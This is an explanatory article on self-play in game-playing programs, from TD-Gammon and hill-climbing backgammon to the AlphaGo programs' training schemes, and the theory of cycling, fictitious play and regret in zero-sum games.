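According to Tesauro's figures, TD-Gammon narrowly lost every series, although Papoudakis and colleagues write that it "managed to win against the human champion". In the last series, Robertie, a former world champion, trailed until he moved ahead in the final game. Hans Berliner's program BKG had beaten the reigning world champion in a short match in 1979, but Robertie rated it below TD-Gammon. Tesauro acknowledged that a few dozen games are a small sample in a game with dice. Robertie estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans and thought its steadiness would make it the favourite in a long session.

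Self-play also led the program to moves that experts had rejected. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which exposes a piece in the hope of making a strong point next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting its two rearmost pieces higher, as the 1992 network without hand-made inputs already had. TD-Gammon's rollouts, in which a program plays each option to the end thousands of times with different dice, supported the split. Some top players tried it and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

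### Rough estimates and simple lessons first

The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while choosing well between moves usually requires much finer distinctions. The errors mostly cancelled when it compared moves, because the positions that can follow one roll are similar and the network misjudged them by similar amounts. Tesauro gave the example of two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is accurate but picks the worse move, whereas one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but still picks the better move.

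The network also learned simple ideas first. Those it picked up in the first few thousand games, such as "blots are bad", need only a linear function of the board, a weighted sum in which each feature has the same value whatever surrounds it. In backgammon such a function already plays better than a typical human beginner, so the network soon became a competent opponent for itself. It could then learn ideas that depend on context, such as that the point next to the home area is valuable for blocking early in the game but a liability near the end. Tesauro doubted that a linear start would help as much in chess or Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it.

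### What the dice contributed

The dice were central to Tesauro's explanation. They forced the network to explore, because the rolls led to new positions even when it always played the move it rated best. They also helped games to end, giving the network a result to learn from. Pieces in backgammon move only forward unless the opponent hits them, so even random players finish eventually. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat a cycle of moves forever. Finally, the dice made the chance of winning easier to learn, because a small change in a backgammon position usually changes that chance only slightly. In chess, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and moving one pawn can change which.

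Tesauro warned that self-play in deterministic games, which have no chance element, could explore only a narrow range of positions. It might then produce "some horrible strategy" whose predictions still came true whenever the program played itself. In such a game, a network that always chooses its top-scoring move plays the same game against itself every time until its weights change. If it predicts a draw throughout that game and the game ends in a draw, every difference Y(t+1) − Y(t) in the update formula is zero and the weights never change again. But a human who plays a different second move may win easily.

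As evidence, Tesauro cited pathologies found in checkers and Go, but the papers he cited support him only partly. Samuel failed to make his checkers program learn while playing both sides, and he described local optima, but he did not trace the failure to a narrow range of games. In the Go study, *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski treated a "suboptimal fixed state" as a practical risk, and avoided it by choosing moves at random, with better-scoring moves more likely. They argued that it should not happen in theory, because White would learn to predict and exploit Black's peculiarities, forcing Black's predictions to change.

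Random moves did not make self-play work as well in Go as it had in backgammon. A network with 40 hidden units, adapted from Tesauro's design, needed 659,000 games of self-play on a small nine-by-nine board to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. A second network, which looked for the same local patterns all over the board and learned to predict the fate of every point as well as the overall result, needed only 3,000 games, so much of the difficulty lay in the first network's design. The AlphaGo programs later combined self-play with a search that also added variety.

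Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, also found that random choice was an unreliable way to add variety to training, and that a program directing its own training could overlook important situations. Her remedy, "lesson and practice" training, alternated short sessions against an expert with longer periods of self-directed practice.

### Learning backgammon by trial and mutation

Pollack and Blair suspected that TD-Gammon's success owed more to backgammon than to its learning method. They tested this by replacing TD(λ) with hill-climbing, one of the simplest methods available, which makes no predictions and computes no gradients. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, with 3,980 weights that all started at zero. Hill-climbing adds small random changes to the current champion's weights and plays the resulting mutant against the champion. If the mutant wins more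 than half the games, it becomes the new champion.

The champions improved quickly and then declined. Pollack and Blair blamed luck, since a few games of backgammon cannot separate two similar players, and a lucky novice could replace a good champion. They called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for a few months in 1990. Their first remedy was to play games in pairs with the same dice, swapping sides. They also moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards a winning mutant's weights:

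champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

The contests also became harder. A mutant had to win three games out of four at first, five out of six after 10,000 generations, and seven out of eight after 70,000. If the games were independent, a mutant exactly as strong as the champion would meet the first requirement 31% of the time and the last about 3.5% of the time.

Pollack and Blair measured progress against PUBEVAL, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The champion's win rate rose from zero to about 33% after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000. Their best players reached about 45%. To their surprise, successful challenges became more frequent as the champion improved. They sampled 1,000 mutants at each of several distances from the champions of generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and found that mutants of later champions were more likely to beat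 them. A small change to a good network usually leaves most of its moves intact, so the mutant still plays well and needs only a few better choices to win.

The method was fragile. When Pollack and Blair tried to evolve ten more players with the same settings, nine failed to become competitive. They had based the fixed timetable on the first run, and it raised the standard before enough mutants were winning. When they instead raised the standard only after more than 15% of challenges had succeeded over 1,000 generations, all ten new players became competitive, though none was quite as good as the first.

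### A fixed opponent or oneself?

To measure what self-play added, Pollack and Blair trained champions against an opponent that never changed, which they called the foil. The champion and the mutant each played the foil with the same dice, and the champion's weights changed only if it lost all its games and the mutant won all of them. The foils were the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the first run. For comparison, another set of runs used the champion itself as the foil. Each result was an average of four runs.

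Training against the weakest foil was fast at first, then slowed as the learner began to win most of its games. Training against the strongest foil started very slowly and sped up as the learner's chances approached 50%. Self-play did better than training against any of the three foils. A rough calculation explains the pattern. If the champion and the mutant each beat the foil independently with probability p, the champion loses while the mutant wins with probability p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, so a much weaker or stronger foil yields fewer useful comparisons. Self-play keeps p near 0.5 without anyone having to choose the opponent. The test doesn't show that self-play beats training against a strong opponent in general, since even the best foil won only 40% of its games against PUBEVAL.

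The Go experiments were less favourable to self-play. A network that trained against Wally soon overtook an identical one that trained against itself, which Schraudolph and colleagues attributed to the benefit of a skilled opponent. To keep the two sides matched, they mixed random moves into Wally's play and used fewer as the network improved. After about 2,000 games the network began to overfit to Wally and got worse against a commercial program, Many Faces of Go. After another 1,000 training games against Many Faces, the network reliably beat that program at a low playing level.

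### Mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair described self-play as a "meta-game of learning" played on top of the original game, in which a teacher tries to expose a student's weaknesses and the student tries to avoid correction. One program fills both roles, which keeps the teacher's questions at the right difficulty but also allows teacher and student to collude. Pollack and Blair used the term "mediocre stable states" for Nash equilibria of the meta-game in which learning stops while play is still poor.

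Such a state can take several forms. In tic-tac-toe or chess, the student can aim for draws or always steer into the same type of game, so the teacher finds nothing to correct. If the rules exclude draws, the two sides can take turns losing on purpose through bad early moves, so each wins half its games and they look evenly matched. Pollack and Blair compared this to pupils rewarding a teacher with good evaluations for not asking harder questions.

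They hypothesized that backgammon prevents these states from forming. It has no draws, and the dice stop either side from keeping the game within a narrow range of positions. Throwing games is also difficult, because a bad early move seldom gives the opponent an easy win.

To support this last point, they measured how long the outcome of a game stays uncertain. For each move number up to 120, they collected 100 games in which their best network played itself and the two sides could still hit each other. They then played out each position with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. The chance of winning started near 50% and typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the sides were in contact, so the network could learn from the consequences of almost every move. By contrast, in Monopoly, which also uses dice, an early lead in property tends to grow, and a player who has fallen behind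 learns little from the rest of the game.

Pollack and Blair had argued in an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, that dice alone could not explain the program's success, because researchers who added randomness to deterministic games had generally not succeeded. Neither Pollack and Blair nor Tesauro trained a program on backgammon without dice, so the case that dice helped rests on comparisons with checkers, Go and Monopoly, which differ from backgammon in many other ways.

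### Tesauro's reply

In their earlier paper, Pollack and Blair called Tesauro's learning method "non-essential" to TD-Gammon's success. In the 1998 version, they granted it "some advantage" but still gave most of the credit to self-play and backgammon itself. Both claims depended on their hill-climber being about as strong as Tesauro's 1992 networks. They couldn't check this directly, because they had no access to Gammontool or Neurogammon and Tesauro had not tested his 1992 networks against PUBEVAL.

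Tesauro's response in the same issue of *Machine Learning*, *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), reported the missing test. Over 10,000 games against PUBEVAL, his 1992 networks won 50.7% with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. The 20-unit network was almost the same size as Pollack and Blair's, which typically won 40% and reached 45% once. Tesauro's network was also slightly handicapped because it played for gammons in a test that counted only wins. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

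Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function of the board. PUBEVAL consists of two linear functions, one for races and one for everything else, so a network with hidden units ought to be able to beat it, but the hill-climber could not even match it. Tesauro then repeated the experiment with a slightly different kind of random noise and reached 41%. The network's weights were still very small when progress stopped. Each hidden unit passes its input x through the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is almost a straight line near zero, so a network whose units all stay in that range computes little more than a weighted sum. At x = 0.1 the curve gives 0.525, the same to three decimals as the line 0.5 + x/4, but at x = 3 the curve gives 0.95 and the line 1.25.

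Tesauro called this a working hypothesis, and left open whether hill-climbing would find the nonlinear part with far more training. His results weaken the claim that the learning method hardly mattered, since TD(λ)'s win rate was about 11 to 16 percentage points higher with a network of nearly the same size. They don't contradict Pollack and Blair's other finding, that random mutation and self-play took a network from winning no games to winning 40% against a program trained on expert judgement, without settling into a mediocre stable state. Tesauro called it surprising that this method worked at all.

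## Which opponents did the AlphaGo programs train against?

Tesauro had warned that self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions in games without dice, and Go has no dice. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search the game to its end. Between 2015 and 2017 the AI company DeepMind built several Go programs that learned partly or entirely from self-play, using three rules for choosing the opponent.

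| Program | Who played the training games | When a new version took over |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016), policy network | The newest policy against a random earlier version | It joined the opponent pool every 500 updates |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The best player so far against itself | After winning more than 55% of 400 games against the best player |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The latest network against itself | Immediately |

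Accounts of these programs sometimes mix up their rules for choosing opponents. Papoudakis and colleagues write that recent self-play work in Go chose the opponent at random from the current and previous versions of the network, citing the AlphaZero paper. But AlphaZero used only its latest network, and AlphaGo Zero did not sample past opponents either. Only the policy network of the original AlphaGo was trained this way.

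### AlphaGo's pool of earlier policies

AlphaGo learned in stages, as Silver, Huang and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, explained in 2016. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved through self-play. In each update, the current policy played 128 games against a version drawn at random from a pool. Both sides chose moves directly from their networks' probabilities, without looking ahead. The update rule was

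Δρ ∝ z · ∂log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ is the list of weights, p(a | s) is the probability of the move a that the policy played in position s, and z is 1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost. The rule makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. Individual moves are often credited wrongly, but good moves occur more often in won games, so the errors average out. In a second training pass, Silver and colleagues replaced z with z − v(s), where v(s) is the predicted result. A win from a position that looked nearly won (v = 0.9) then counts for 0.1, while a win from a poor position (v = −0.5) counts for 1.5.

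The opponent pool started with the policy trained on human games and gained a copy of the current policy every 500 updates, so it held about 20 versions after 10,000 updates. Silver and colleagues said they used a pool to avoid overfitting to the current policy. Training took one day on 50 graphics processors. The resulting policy beat the one trained on human games in more than 80% of games. Without search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

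AlphaGo also had a value network, which predicted the winner from a given position. It was trained on games the final policy played only against itself. Neither side changed during these games, so the network was learning to predict games between two fixed players, the case in which Tesauro had thought it reasonable to expect success. The main risk was overfitting, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result. A network trained on complete human games memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new games. They also made the games more varied by playing one completely random move in each, just before the position they kept.

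In matches, AlphaGo chose its candidate moves with the human-trained policy, which worked better for this than the stronger policy trained against the opponent pool. This is presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The stronger policy was used to train the value network, which worked better when it learned from that policy's games than from games between human-trained policies. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

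### Tree search as policy improvement

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a single network that takes in the board and its recent history and returns two outputs: a probability p for every move and a value v for the position, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Its weights start at random, and training runs as a loop whose steps overlap in time:

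1. The best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself and runs a tree search before every move.
2. The program stores each position with the search's move probabilities π and the eventual result z for the player to move.
3. Training adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.
4. The checkpoint plays 400 games against the best player and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

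The search consists of 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of possible continuations. At each position it takes the move with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

N(s, a) counts how often earlier simulations took move a, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions they reached. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. That term favours moves that have a high network probability and that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. After the simulations, the search assigns each move a probability proportional to its visit count.

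Suppose a position has two legal moves and c is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but the positions after A are worth 0.1 on average and those after B 0.2. Early on, A gets most of the visits because of its high probability. After 100 simulations, A has about 55 visits and B about 45. After 1,600, A has about 300 and B about 1,300. The search has now given 81% of its visits to B, and training moves the network's probabilities towards these visit shares. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason. The next search starts from better probabilities and can look further into the promising moves.

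Training minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c′ · ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities p approach the search's probabilities π. The third discourages large weights θ, with c′ a small constant. In the example, if the player to move wins and the network had predicted 0.2, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is about 1.35 with the old probabilities and falls to about 0.5 once they match the search's.

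The value target is the actual result of the game, not a later prediction as in TD-Gammon. A network that always predicted a level game would have no error until the last move under TD-Gammon's rule, but it would have an error at every position with the actual result as the target.

The search also chooses moves for both sides, using the same network to look for the opponent's best replies. The target π is therefore closer to the best move against a strong reply than to a best response to one particular opponent, such as always playing scissors against an opponent who favours paper.

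*MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of programs of this type, notes researchers' finding, however, that AlphaZero's search ensures a better policy only if it evaluates every move at the root of the tree. Suppose a network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third wins. A search with two simulations tries the first two moves, finds that both lose, and never reaches the third. It recommends each losing move half the time, whereas the network alone would play the winning move one time in five. Such errors are rarer with 1,600 simulations, but the search may still miss some moves, because a Go position can have more than 300 legal ones.

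Running more simulations per move improves the policy targets but leaves time for fewer games, and each game provides only one result for training the value output. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reduced this conflict in the open program KataGo by varying the size of the search. Early in training, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, and trained its policy only on the large searches. This averages 225 simulations per move, so the same computation produces about 2.7 times as many games as 600 on every turn. In Wu's comparisons, this worked better than several fixed search sizes.

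### The 55% gate

In AlphaGo Zero, the network in training plays none of the training games until it passes the test in step 4. Silver and colleagues introduced the test to maintain the quality of the data, and set the bar at 55% "to avoid selecting on noise alone". Over 400 games, an equally strong challenger's share of wins has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. A score of 55% is two standard errors above half, so an equal challenger exceeds it only about 2% of the time, whereas it would pass a 50% bar almost half the time.

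The threshold also delays real improvements. A checkpoint that wins 52% of games in the long run passes about one time in ten, and one that wins 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points, passes about half the time. The delay does little harm, because the network keeps training and the next checkpoint may be stronger. The three-day run produced about 700 checkpoints, and testing each one over 400 games added about 280,000 games, or 6% of the number played in training.

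The gate cannot detect a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, then A replaces B, C replaces A and B replaces C, and every challenger passes easily. Only matches against older players would reveal the cycle.

### AlphaZero's latest network

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) removed the gate. AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually and always plays against its latest version, as TD-Gammon did. It also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly the same settings. Because chess has draws, AlphaZero predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning.

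AlphaZero became strong without the gate. After 34 hours of training on Go, it won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. An equally strong player would win 60 or more about 3% of the time, so AlphaZero was probably stronger. But the match doesn't show that removing the gate helped, because AlphaZero had also trained more. It had played 21 million training games with 800 simulations per move, while AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million with 1,600, so AlphaZero had used about twice as much search if the games were equally long. It had also trained on twice as many positions.

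Among the open reimplementations, *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) followed AlphaZero and generated games with the newest network, while Wu's KataGo kept a looser gate, which a candidate passes by winning at least 100 of 200 games. A candidate as strong as the current network passes slightly more than half the time, and one that would win only 40% of games almost never does, so the gate mainly blocks candidates that are clearly weaker. Each KataGo candidate averages the weights of four recent snapshots, which reduces the effect of a single bad update.

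### Exploration without dice

AlphaGo Zero needed a substitute for the variety that dice had given TD-Gammon, and Silver and colleagues added randomness in two places. One is a temperature τ, which controls how closely the choice of move follows the visit counts:

π(a) ∝ N(s, a)^(1/τ)

For the first 30 moves of each training game, τ is 1, so the program plays each move with a probability proportional to that move's visit count. In the earlier example, it would play A in 19% of games and B in 81%. From move 31 on, τ is close to zero, so the program always plays the most visited move. This varies the early moves between games while keeping later play strong.

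The other source is noise in the search itself. Before each search, the program mixes random numbers into the network's probabilities at the current position:

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The list η is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter of 0.03 concentrates the noise on a few moves, roughly a dozen on an empty board. If a move has a network probability of 0.001 and a noise value of 0.2, its probability in the search rises to about 0.05, so the search is likely to try it. If the move turns out badly, its average value falls and the search tries other moves. AlphaZero used parameters of 0.3 for chess and 0.15 for shogi, which have fewer legal moves than Go. Evaluation games use a temperature near zero instead of choosing moves at random, so that the players play at full strength.

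Unlike dice, the noise distorts the training target. Most of the moves it promotes are bad, but the search still visits them a few times, and the network learns to give them some probability because it trains on the visit counts. Wu also noticed that the search can drop a good move after one poor evaluation. KataGo therefore gives each noisy move a minimum number of visits, then subtracts the visits that the search would not have made on its own before it stores the target. With these and other changes, KataGo surpassed the final ELF OpenGo model using about one fiftieth of the computation.

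Self-play can also lose variety by accident. Early in their main run, Tian and colleagues found that their network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. The stored games then contained too few wins for Black, which could have reinforced the error. Their program corrected this by sampling equal numbers of games won by each side. As a different safeguard, AlphaGo Zero played on past the point where it would have resigned in 10% of its games, to measure how often it was giving up games it could have won.

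### How strong AlphaGo Zero became

The first AlphaGo Zero run took three days and 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours the two played 100 games under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero won all of them. It used four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Self-play also beat imitation, as it had in Tesauro's tests. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. This network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero learned late in its training to play ladders, long forced capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

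A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the programs had the following Elo ratings:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used almost the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 long games against it, close to the 87% expected from their ratings. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network is rated 2,130 points lower than the full program but is still nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, so it had learned much of what search found.

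### Why did training not go round in circles?

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, without the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting suggested in prior literature". One paper they cited for this concern was Foerster and colleagues' work on outdated replay data. The 100–0 result confirms that the program made real progress, since a player that only cycled through counters to its own earlier play would be unlikely to beat an outside opponent so heavily. The smooth Elo curve is weaker evidence, because Elo cannot represent cycles.

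Tian and colleagues found that Elo ratings can keep rising while models get weaker. If each model beats the one before it in 60% of games, its rating rises by 70 points at each step, or 1,400 points over 20 steps, even if the last model loses to the first. They compared this kind of rating with Nash averaging, which rates each model by its results against an equilibrium mixture of all the models. The Elo curve rose fairly steadily, but the Nash ratings fell between training steps 300,000 and 400,000, so the models had become weaker for a time. The models' strength against fixed opponents also varied a great deal, even at lower learning rates. After comparing models in pairs, Tian and colleagues picked their final model from about 200,000 steps before the end of training.

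One reason to expect less cycling in Go than in rock-paper-scissors is that Go has perfect information. Every position has a fixed value under best play, which satisfies

v*(s) = max over a of −v*(f(s, a))

where f(s, a) is the position after move a, and the minus sign appears because the opponent moves next. A player can therefore play perfectly without randomising, by always choosing a move that reaches the maximum. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, every fixed choice loses to another. Silver and colleagues described their method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information. But this is a property of perfect players. Three imperfect Go programs with different weaknesses can still beat one another in a cycle, and the equation does not show that training will avoid them. The theory of cycling in self-play has more to say about when it will.

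The tree search is another possible explanation, because it takes the opponent's strong replies into account. With unlimited simulations, standard tree search converges to perfect play. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move, so this result is encouraging but does not guarantee perfect play. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues also argued that the search averages the values of many positions, so the network's individual errors tend to cancel, whereas a search that always takes the best line can pass the largest error up to the root of the tree. They did not test this separately.

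The training data may also slow the changes that lead to cycles. Its window of 500,000 games covers 20 rounds of 25,000 games, so the network has to fit the play of several recent versions at once. Unlike the opponents in AlphaGo's pool, however, the old versions in the window only play against themselves, so the loss doesn't penalise a new network for losing to one of them. A window of the same size did not prevent ups and downs in ELF OpenGo.

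A recent experiment tested whether self-play needs the tree search during training. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a value network by looking only one move ahead. At each position the program computes

y = max over a of [R(s, a) − γ · V(f(s, a))]

and training moves V(s) towards y. R(s, a) is the result if the move ends the game and zero otherwise. The program plays both sides, usually with its top-rated move but at random in 30% of turns, and stores the positions in a replay buffer. This is close to what TD-Gammon did, with a larger role for random moves and for old data.

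The method combines three things known to make reinforcement learning unstable: a neural network, targets that come from the network's own predictions, and data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. All 20 training runs still progressed smoothly on Connect Four and on seven-by-seven Hex, a game in which players try to connect two sides of the board. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so Boige and colleagues could measure errors against the true values instead of relying on ratings. Their networks' values were more accurate than those of an AlphaZero program, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move. The runs on Othello and nine-by-nine Go were also stable.

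Tree search during training is therefore not necessary for stable self-play in these games, though searching still helped the programs choose moves. Looking one move ahead, Boige and colleagues' program lost narrowly to AlphaZero at Connect Four and beat it at Hex. At Othello and small-board Go, it was weaker than the published *MiniZero* players, which used 200 simulations per move. Those players became stronger when they used its value network with their own policy and search.

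Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating turns may explain the stability. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. In a single-agent problem, these errors add up as values pass back from later states to earlier ones. In a two-player game, the value changes sign at each turn, so a position that looks too good for one player looks too bad for the other. If each maximum adds an error of 0.05 and γ is 1, the error reaches 0.20 after four steps in a single-agent problem but alternates between 0.05 and 0 in a two-player game.

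They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. All their programs used a replay buffer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of alternating turns from that of old data. They also did not try full-size Go or chess. Plaat (2020) had already written in the textbook *Learning to Play* that there are some intuitions for why programs such as TD-Gammon and AlphaGo succeeded, but that many theoretical questions remain.

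Steady training does not remove every weakness either. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them, although an early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In some of those games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues took as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals could not keep the advantage, but later researchers trained programs to find and exploit such weaknesses in champion Go programs.

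## Does playing against yourself lead to good play?

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly by playing itself, but that doesn't guarantee the same in other games. Good play here means low exploitability. Theoretical guarantees of this depend on the type of game and on whether the trainer keeps the final policy (the last iterate) or the average of all policies from the run (the average iterate).

| Type of game | Last policy | Average policy |
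|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, taking turns, nothing hidden | Reaches an equilibrium if each new policy is an exact best response to the one before | Reaches an equilibrium under fictitious play |
| Two-player zero-sum, with hidden information or simultaneous moves | Can cycle for ever or move away from equilibrium, unless the learning rule corrects for this | Reaches an equilibrium under fictitious play and other "no-regret" rules |
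| Other games | No general guarantee | In general, only a weaker kind of equilibrium |

Garrido-Merchán notes that the weaker kind is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

### Chasing the latest opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always switches to the exact best response to its latest version cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every round, so testing against the previous version would show steady progress, even though the program is back where it started after 300 updates.

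In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The table shows a player that starts with rock and switches whenever its current action ties with another for best.

| Round | Plays | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
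|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1.00, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Rock | 0.38, 0.25, 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 0.44, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Paper | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.10 |

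The average approaches one third for each action, while the current choice keeps switching and always has an exploitability of 1. Progress also depends on details such as how ties are broken. A player that keeps its current action in a tie would have an average of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after ten rounds, with an exploitability of 0.3.

Fictitious play is equivalent to self-play against a pool of all earlier policies, each chosen with equal probability. Playing the average means choosing one past policy at random at the start of a game and following it to the end (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a program that trains against a pool and then plays with only its newest policy. Fictitious play also takes a lot of computation when the policies are neural networks, because every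 round requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

### Small steps

Learning programs usually change their policies by small steps instead of jumping to an exact best response, but small steps alone don't stop the circling. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Let x and y be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4xy, and if both follow the gradient of their own payoff, each step changes the policies to

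x′ = x + εy

y′ = y − εx

where ε is four times the learning rate. Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + ε²)(x² + y²), so every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium at x = y = 0. With ε = 0.1, the pair completes a circuit in about 63 steps and ends it 37% further out than it began. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the path is a closed circle.

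The players' average policies can stay close to equilibrium even as their current policies move away from it. Rearranging the second equation gives x = (y − y′)/ε, so when x is summed over many steps, every value of y cancels except the first and last. If the players start with x = 0.1 and y = 0, their policies are about 0.44 away from equilibrium after 300 steps, but the averages of x and y over those steps are both within 0.02 of zero.

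A more general argument uses regret, the extra amount a player would have earned by always playing its best single action in hindsight. Suppose that over many rounds player 1 earned an average of u per round, and neither player's regret exceeds 0.01 per round. Then no action of player 1 can earn more than u + 0.01 against player 2's average policy. Likewise, player 1's average policy earns at least u − 0.01 against anything player 2 does. The two average policies are therefore close to equilibrium. They approach equilibrium under any learning rule whose regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for many simple rules.

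Follow the regularised leader is one such family. It totals what each action would have earned so far and gives the actions with higher totals more probability, while a penalty called the regulariser keeps it from playing only the leading action. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that when such learners play each other in a zero-sum game, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This behaviour, called Poincaré recurrence, occurs whichever regulariser each player uses.

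*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains that the paths don't drift away because the players' total distance from the equilibrium stays constant, like the energy of a pendulum without friction. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to sequential games with hidden information. The recurrence requires an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. In some adversarial games with a deterministic equilibrium, the policy itself converges.

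For a small game, a program can keep a running average of its strategies. Perolat and colleagues point out that this is hard to do with neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally produce a network that plays the average of their strategies, and storing thousands of networks takes a lot of memory.

### Games with nothing hidden

In a turn-taking game of perfect information such as Go, a player can play perfectly without randomising. In theory, latest-only self-play with exact best responses works in these games. Heinrich and Silver (2016) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game of perfect information.

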